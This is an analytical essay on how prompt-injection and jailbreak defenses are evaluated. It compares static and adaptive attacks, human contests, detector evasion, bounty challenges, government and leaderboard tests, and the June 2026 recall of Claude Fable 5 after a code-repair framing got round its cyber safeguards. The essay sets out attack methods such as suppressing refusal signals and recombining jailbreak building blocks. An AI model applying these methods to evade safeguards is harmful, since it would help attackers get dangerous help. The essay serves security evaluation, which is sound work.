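Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix their plan before reading untrusted text, because attacks on them would be bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They add that these systems suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would need tasks where the plan depends on what the model reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines this class of defense, including several systems reported to stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. But AgentDojo comes only with static attacks,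 so these systems need the same adaptive tests as the others.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, a simulated assistant was given an ordinary task, and contestants tried to divert it by writing text that it would come across while working. They could watch its reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again. The organizers hid the names of the models and didn't say whether a defense was running. Contestants eventually beat every challenge, and their entries included 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

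People and the search program attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors the people, because the program ran once per scenario while up to about 500 contestants could try each one. If 100 contestants each had an independent 5 percent chance on some scenario, at least one would succeed 99 percent of the time.

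Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search program, and the other two did worse than it. So the program was roughly as good as a strong individual, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety. A developer that hires three red-teamers shouldn't expect them to find everything that 500 would.

Most entries in the contest failed. Success rates ranged from 44 percent for Spotlighting on one Gemini model to 0.0 percent for GPT-5 on a travel task. The 0.0 percent could be consistent with every challenge being beaten, because it may be rounded and because the contest normally also required the assistant to finish the user's task, a condition that did not apply in the main results. These rates are a poor guide to which defense works best. On the same Gemini model, entries succeeded more often with Spotlighting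 (44 percent) than without it (29 percent), probably because the entrants were different people or had practiced more.

Automated attacks compare much better with fixed lists of handwritten attacks than with human attackers who adapt. *AGENTVIGIL* describes an automated search that succeeded 71 percent of the time against assistants based on OpenAI's o3-mini and 70 percent against those based on GPT-4o, nearly twice the rate of the handwritten attacks used for comparison. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human and automated attacks together, at least for now.

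### The same detector, broken another way

Some months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had used a different method to get past eight prompt injection defenses (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). Their attacker had white-box access to the model and the defense, and used gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the planted instruction. Every attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases.

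One of the eight was a detector from Protect AI, the company that also made one of the detectors in the later study. It caught 61 percent of the original attacks. Zhan and colleagues then optimized their strings both to make the model follow the attacker's instructions and to avoid detection. The detector caught only 1 percent of the new attacks on one model and 10 percent on the other. Zhan and colleagues used gradients to beat Protect AI's detector, while the later study did it by rewriting sentences.

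Both models were small and old (Vicuna-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters), and white-box access makes the attack much easier. The comparison also mixes the effect of optimizing against the model with the effect of evading the defense. On the Llama model, the plain instruction had worked only 9 percent of the time without any defense, while the optimized attacks worked more than 50 percent of the time against a defense. Much of that increase must come from optimizing against the model, but a static test would still miss the increase.

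### Smaller gaps in later comparisons

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses of the same kinds. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful static attack against each defense worked 21.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

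The two figures come from different test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks needed too many resources to run on that many, so the researchers used only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in those cases. That choice alone would make the adaptive attacks look stronger. The averages over all the attacks on Qwen3-4B help separate the effect of this choice from the effect of adapting the attacks.

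| Defense | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% |
| Spotlighting | 29% | 28% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 10% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 3% | 34% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4% | 13% |

On the undefended model, adaptive attacks did no better than static ones, even though they were tested on easier cases. The adaptive attacks were therefore not stronger in general, but they were stronger against PromptGuard and PIGuard, most likely because those detectors had learned to recognize the static attacks. On average, PIGuard gave no protection against adaptive attacks, though it had looked like the best defense in the table.

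Prompt Sandwiching halved the success of both kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues had found it almost worthless against their search, so it may help only against weaker attackers. MetaSecAlign also kept much of its advantage.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark Jain, Hartmann and Li presented in 2026, provides a cleaner comparison. An attacking model tries to manipulate another model in 21 scenarios, reading each response before it writes the next attack. The defending model has no memory of earlier attempts. With the same scenarios, models and scoring, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

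But the attacker also got 14 more attempts, which alone could account for much of the increase. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14 percent of the time. Wallace and colleagues' experiment held the number of queries equal, so it is better evidence that learning from failures helps.

Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, much like the crowd in the contest. Average success rates hid large differences between scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent), but in one scenario they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent against GPT-5.4. For an attacker who can choose the scenario, the 60 percent rate matters much more than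 the 8.3 percent average.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield defends against jailbreaks, so it is closer to a misuse safeguard than most of the defenses above. It checks the model's internal activations for two signals, one associated with toxic content and one with a known kind of jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings, even when they adapted the attacks to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal.

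Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker has to suppress only one of the two signals JBShield checks for. Simple attacks based on this idea didn't work consistently, but their third method did. It weakens the toxic signal along with the internal signal that normally leads the model to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average and 53.4 percent at best. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples didn't fix the problem.

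Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures the refusal signal at several points in the model's calculation and flags prompts with an unusual pattern. An attacker has to suppress refusal to get an answer but also keep the pattern ordinary to avoid detection, and these aims conflict. Derya and Sunar attacked their own defense with full knowledge of it. Their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computing power.

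This result is promising, but the method adds real overhead, and the result comes from the designers' own attack. They acknowledge that other researchers have beaten similar detectors. They also recount that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released versions of Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack that Circuit Breakers' designers had already tried. (That attack alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it requires control of the model.) Someone else could also break the new defense after studying it.

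He and colleagues also propose a defense that trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. They generated the training attacks with an attacking model rewarded for both variety and success. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The variety and the checking both seem to matter. The search attack succeeded in 50 percent of cases after training on static attacks alone, 17.5 percent after training on the varied attacks, and 7.5 percent, or 3 cases out of 40, when training also rewarded the checking.

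The six attacks could revise their text based on the results, but they were general methods, and none was designed to target this defense's reasoning step. The researchers have already found a weakness in that step, where the model sometimes recognized a planted instruction as untrustworthy but still followed it.

### A test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5

The AI Security Lab of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin tested commercial models instead of separate defenses. Its head, Nicola Franco, describes the work in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The June 2026 test covered two of Anthropic's models, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The lab used its own attack software, HackAgent, and states that it had no affiliation with Anthropic.

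An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, based on 7,826 harmful requests. In tree search, it explored several lines of attack and revised the promising ones over at most three steps. In persuasion, it rewrote the request once, without feedback. The fixed templates used old tricks such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

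| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Part of the gap between the first and last rows comes from how attempts were counted. A whole tree search counts as one attempt, but the lab tried six templates on each request and counted each try separately. The templates produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1 percent. The equivalent figure for Fable 5 is 0.2 percent. Counted by request, tree search was at least 8 times as successful as the templates on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as successful on Fable 5. The ratios in the table are 50 and well over 100.

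The gap between the tree search and the templates also reflects more than the value of feedback. On Fable 5, about half of the tree search's apparent successes came at the first step, before it had much chance to learn from refusals. Much of its advantage probably comes from writing a new prompt for each request, which the templates can't do. Whether the advantage comes from feedback or new prompts, it is a reason not to rely on old jailbreaks as a test.

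Fable 5 returned a blank response to 44 percent of the tree search and persuasion prompts. Among prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1 percent of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent on Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5 does better under tree search mostly because it fails to reply more often. That may be right, but a blank response is still a failed attack, so the 5.0 percent figure is a better measure of the protection.

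These percentages cover requests ranging from copyright infringement to ransomware, so they don't measure the failure rate for serious misuse. Tree search succeeded on 11.4 percent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but on about 1 percent or fewer of those to the two Fable models. The study also doesn't model production measures such as output filters and account monitoring, which would stop some of the attacks. But the true rates could also be higher, because the attacks were general methods with small budgets and the judges saw only the answers that a first scoring program had flagged.

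### Why the smaller gaps matter

Static tests made the defenses look better than they were even when attackers had limited resources. The attackers in the later experiments had 15 attempts, three rounds of revision, or a method that nobody had adjusted for the target. A rise from 22 to 42 percent is much smaller than one from 2 to 96, but it answers the most common objection to Nasr and colleagues, that nobody faces an attacker with unlimited resources.

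The gap also varies too much for a developer to correct for it. In He and colleagues' averages, the static rate was about right for Prompt Sandwiching but ten times too low for PIGuard. A developer that knows only the static rate can't tell how far off it is for its own safeguard, and the defenses with the best static results may only have learned to recognize the attacks used in the test.

A low success rate under adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a high one, because the attack may have been weak. Nasr and colleagues apply this caution to their own attacks, and warn designers not to treat them as a target. They write that an experiment can't prove that a defense is robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly such a failure supports the defense depends on how hard the testers tried to break it.

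By that rule, the 7 percent for JBShield's replacement and the 7.5 percent for He and colleagues' defense are the success rates of the best attacks that each defense's designers could manage or chose to run. Both are better evidence than a static test, but JBShield's designers had also run an attack that took account of their defense, and it never succeeded.

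## Bounties, government tests and leaderboards on deployed systems

Designers may stop attacking their own defense too early, so some developers pay outsiders to attack it or give a government institute access to test it. Independent groups also test commercial models without being invited. These tests usually cover a complete system, with refusal training and classifiers working together, so they reveal more about real products than experiments on a single defense do.

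### Two challenges from Anthropic

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that check both requests and answers, mainly for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of principles that define which content to allow (recipes for mustard) and which to block (recipes for mustard gas). Claude uses the list to generate many example prompts and answers. Anthropic then varies these, for instance by translating them or imitating the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results.

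Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. By Anthropic's estimate, the 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours in two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

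An updated version of the classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. While 339 people got past the first question, only four got past all eight, and they did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It considered another borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the jailbreak for some of the other questions.

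Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could update them after noticing an attack. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

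The prizes probably affected the result too. Anthropic announced them on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. All four successes came after the announcement, but by then people had also had several days of practice, so we can't tell how much the money helped. Someone who got seven answers had no prize to claim, and neither did anyone who came second. (Anthropic later decided to pay all four winners, at a total cost of $55,000.)

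Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that the first challenge counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak for only some of the ten questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic's choice makes sense if the attacker has a long project, but finding no universal jailbreaks is little evidence that the safeguards would stop someone who needs only one answer.

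In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system uses probes as well as lightweight classifiers, which screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more computation. It uses a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline classifier and refuses only 0.05 percent of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

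This clean result doesn't show that the successor is harder to break than the earlier system. In the public challenge, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would have a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The calculation is rough because it treats every hour as equally productive, and the later testers may have been more skilled. The evidence that the successor costs less and refuses fewer requests is much stronger.

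The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that took months to develop and later succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

### How long the UK institute's experts needed

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) poses as attackers and works with the largest AI companies to fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI again said that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

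Every system eventually failed, so the time needed to break each one is a more useful measurement. The institute attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

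The second search took about 42 times as long as the first, but this ratio comes from only one search per system. If both systems were equally hard to break and the time to a first success varied like the waiting time for a random event, the second search would take at least 42 times as long about 2 percent of the time. So the second system was probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be far from 42. The institute may also have picked this pair because the contrast was large.

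When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several steps. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. We can't compare this directly with the seven hours for biology, because the institute has often found other kinds of misuse much easier to unlock than biological misuse, so six hours may be a good result for a cyber safeguard.

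Times like these are more informative than a count of successes, but they depend on who is searching. A team that has broken dozens of systems gets faster, so a safeguard can improve without taking longer to break. The institute also doesn't name the systems in its main comparison or publish the attacks. It has good reason to withhold the attacks, since others could use them, but without these details nobody outside the institute and the companies can repeat the tests or check how similar the two searches were.

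### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a test that compares companies under nearly identical conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-plays, encodings and follow-up questions, and wrote software to recombine them. They took most of the blocks from public sources but adapted them, because companies tend to block widely shared prompts.

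The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. If an attack worked on at least half of eight requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of that set.

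| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The red-teamer hadn't tailored these attacks to any particular model, and tailored attacks might succeed even more often.

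The gap between the companies is too large to be an artifact of the test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even had a slight disadvantage, because the researchers ran the first stage on them at medium reasoning and on the other two models at high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

The counts for individual domains are less certain, because the automated judges missed many successes. Human red-teamers checked 600 answers from an earlier set of models and found that the judges had missed 23.6 percent of the true jailbreaks overall and 33 percent of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of the answers from a perfect biological jailbreak, that jailbreak would score about 67 percent and not count as universal. Strong jailbreaks may produce answers that are easier to recognize, since ten expert-guided attacks did count as universal in biology on the older Grok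 4.3. But the judges' errors are a reason to be cautious about the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology.

Judging errors probably don't explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human check included 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review, none was a true jailbreak.

The leaderboard also doesn't score how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. The tests of Constitutional Classifiers are more informative on this point because Anthropic reported refusals as well as robustness.

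### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. But an attacker needs one jailbreak he can rely on rather than many, and he has to pay for the tests that show it is reliable.

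Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, in which the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. It also corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations of each other, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten different weaknesses. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the estimated cost is $206, more than eight times the figure in the announcement. The equivalent for Gemini is $581. Both sums are still small, but they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

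The search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could not calculate a cost per success. They instead calculated the $14,200 figure from the rule of three's upper limit on the success rate. By their formula, the figure would have been about ten times higher if they had run ten times as many tests and still found no jailbreak, so it reflects the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found none.

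The figure is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, if one exists. If the success rate were at its upper limit, an attacker would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak after spending a tenth of that amount.

### Zero in 1,000

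By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 puts an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the share of such attacks that are universal. That is well below the 6.3 percent that were universal on Grok 4.5. But if all 100 million combinations were equally likely to be drawn, up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5.

The 500 expert-guided attacks don't tighten the limit by an exact amount, because one person chose them and they aren't a random sample. But that person's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, so their complete failure on the other two models is stronger evidence than another 500 random failures would be.

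The limit also applies only to universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't conflict with Franco's finding that tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5 for 5 percent of the requests in a much broader set.

The 0.3 percent figure covers only attacks made from FAR.AI's list of building blocks. The researchers deliberately excluded a large and important group, all methods that revise an attack after seeing how the target responds, because running such a search for each combination and request would have taken too many resources. The leaderboard is therefore a static evaluation. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where the excluded methods can be particularly effective.

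A static test can still expose a weak safeguard, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards uses one this way. The standard requires a model to resist known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks in the five domains. Other companies already use defenses that can meet this requirement, including filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails the standard lacks up-to-date security, but a model that meets it isn't necessarily secure. This is a sensible use of a fixed list of attacks, because a universal jailbreak that works proves a weakness even if nobody adapted it to the target.

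### Why some developers do better

The UK institute found little sign that more capable models are better at recognizing an attack. In a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Timm and colleagues agree, and say the most robust systems they tested seem to result from more than a year of work on layered defenses.

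If effort matters most, the ranking of companies could change quickly. In August, F5 (2026), a security company with its own leaderboard, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security. But its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page later ranked a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third, two places above Claude Opus 5. This is a reason not to treat the July results as permanent for any developer, although F5 uses different tests, so its ranking doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's.

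A new release also doesn't always improve on the previous one. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, they found at least about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI argues in its announcement that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest leading model, because an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. This is convincing if the weaker model can give equally good help. The leaderboard doesn't show whether it can, because its judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. If the best-protected model is also much more capable in the relevant domain, its safeguards still keep attackers from getting the most serious help, at least for a while. The UK institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems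 give society time to prepare before cheaper models reach the same ability.

### Why a clean record doesn't last

FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreaks, but the UK institute's experts had already found one in six hours. The experts could study the model's responses and devise new attacks, while FAR.AI had fixed its attacks in advance.

Repeated testing makes this kind of reversal more likely. Suppose a safeguard has ten weaknesses and one attack method can find six of them. Once the developer fixes those six, the method finds nothing. It can't find the other four, so its clean result doesn't show whether a different method would find them. OpenAI, for example, reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and that it reproduces, fixes and retests any that people report.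 Such a search should remove most of the weaknesses that a much smaller test like FAR.AI's could find. OpenAI plans to keep searching while the model is in use, which makes sense if new methods keep appearing.

The same problem will affect the leaderboard. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses, and it offers that version to governments and established researchers on request. This is responsible, but if a company blocks those particular combinations, its score on the same test will improve more than its security. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks over time. To measure real improvement, it would need to include some the companies haven't seen.

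Withholding details also makes it hard for outsiders to interpret a change in results. After the institute reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI's later clean result might mean the updates fixed the weakness, or only that a fixed list of attacks was never likely to find it.

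## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Before the release, testers had attacked the same safeguards for thousands of hours without reporting a universal jailbreak.

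### The tests before release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders of critical software. Fable 5's cyber safeguards screen traffic in two stages, like Constitutional Classifiers++. If they block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions had a fallback.

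According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The launch announcement reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but added that the UK institute had "made progress towards one". If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, they would find none in 1,000 hours about three quarters of the time.

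Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) quotes the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, the institute's red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

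Whether this was already a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic's definition requires that the user can work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and the institute's jailbreak fell short of that on long tasks. But the 2025 challenge used only eight questions, and a jailbreak that reliably got the model to answer single questions might have qualified under its rules.

Some of the other evidence was weaker than it looked. The public part of the bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. An outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques, but this was a static evaluation. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

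### From release to withdrawal

Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards within 48 hours of release, but it cites only his account. The Amazon researchers' finding had far greater consequences.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

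The administration and Anthropic describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Willison, who was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

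### How serious the bypass was

Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security and has said that Anthropic didn't pay her. Her *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, gives the best description of the research. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

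Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could produce the same results. Its June 12 statement mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

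This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws were easy to find, and the same approach might have given access to Fable 5's greater skill on harder code. Checking this would require trying the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says in its post that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe such a test.

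About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, writing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper. Their general claim also conflicts with the System Card, in which Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The letter is more convincing on the narrower point that other models could review code as Fable 5 had in Amazon's tests.

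The government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, the same bypass is more worrying on Fable 5 than on a weaker model, because the next person to use it may get more out of the model. Another source blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

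Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases. Anthropic would probably be right if the government applied that standard to every leading model, since no developer has shown that its model resists all narrow jailbreaks. The official's version of the standard would apply only to models at the level of Mythos or above, but other companies' models will reach that level too. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

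The directive is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was. The administration was already fighting with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin does little damage. A wider margin gives people more ways to bypass the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous, so counting bypasses alone can make a cautious system look worse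 than a lax one.

Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, meaning that each unlocked requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful ones. It described the Amazon case as borderline and said it involved only routine defensive work. Yet under Anthropic's own scheme, finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous, and the exploit code seems even closer to what the classifiers are supposed to stop. Because Anthropic draws these boundaries itself, outsiders have reason to want an agreed severity scale. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon and others.

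To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without weakening the model for defenders. She was right at least about the harm to defenders, and in July she was still complaining that restrictions were slowing them down.

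The 99 percent figure is a static result for an attack that Anthropic trained the classifier to block, and the company doesn't report how many variations it tried.

A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the new classifier therefore mainly changes which model helps the user. The classifier would matter more if people could also have used the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find, a possibility that Anthropic plays down.

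### What the bypass says about the earlier tests

Testers found no universal jailbreak before release. The Amazon report is consistent with that result, since the jailbreak it describes is narrow. But it doesn't confirm the result, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon's researchers were looking for a universal jailbreak.

The report showed that Fable 5 would find vulnerabilities for a stranger when the request sounded like ordinary maintenance. The partner's tests with 30 public jailbreak techniques had not revealed this. Someone could easily have concluded otherwise from the launch announcement, which claimed that the classifiers kept the model from making "any progress" on offensive cyber tasks. Strictly speaking, the partner's result still stands, because a request to repair code isn't obviously harmful.

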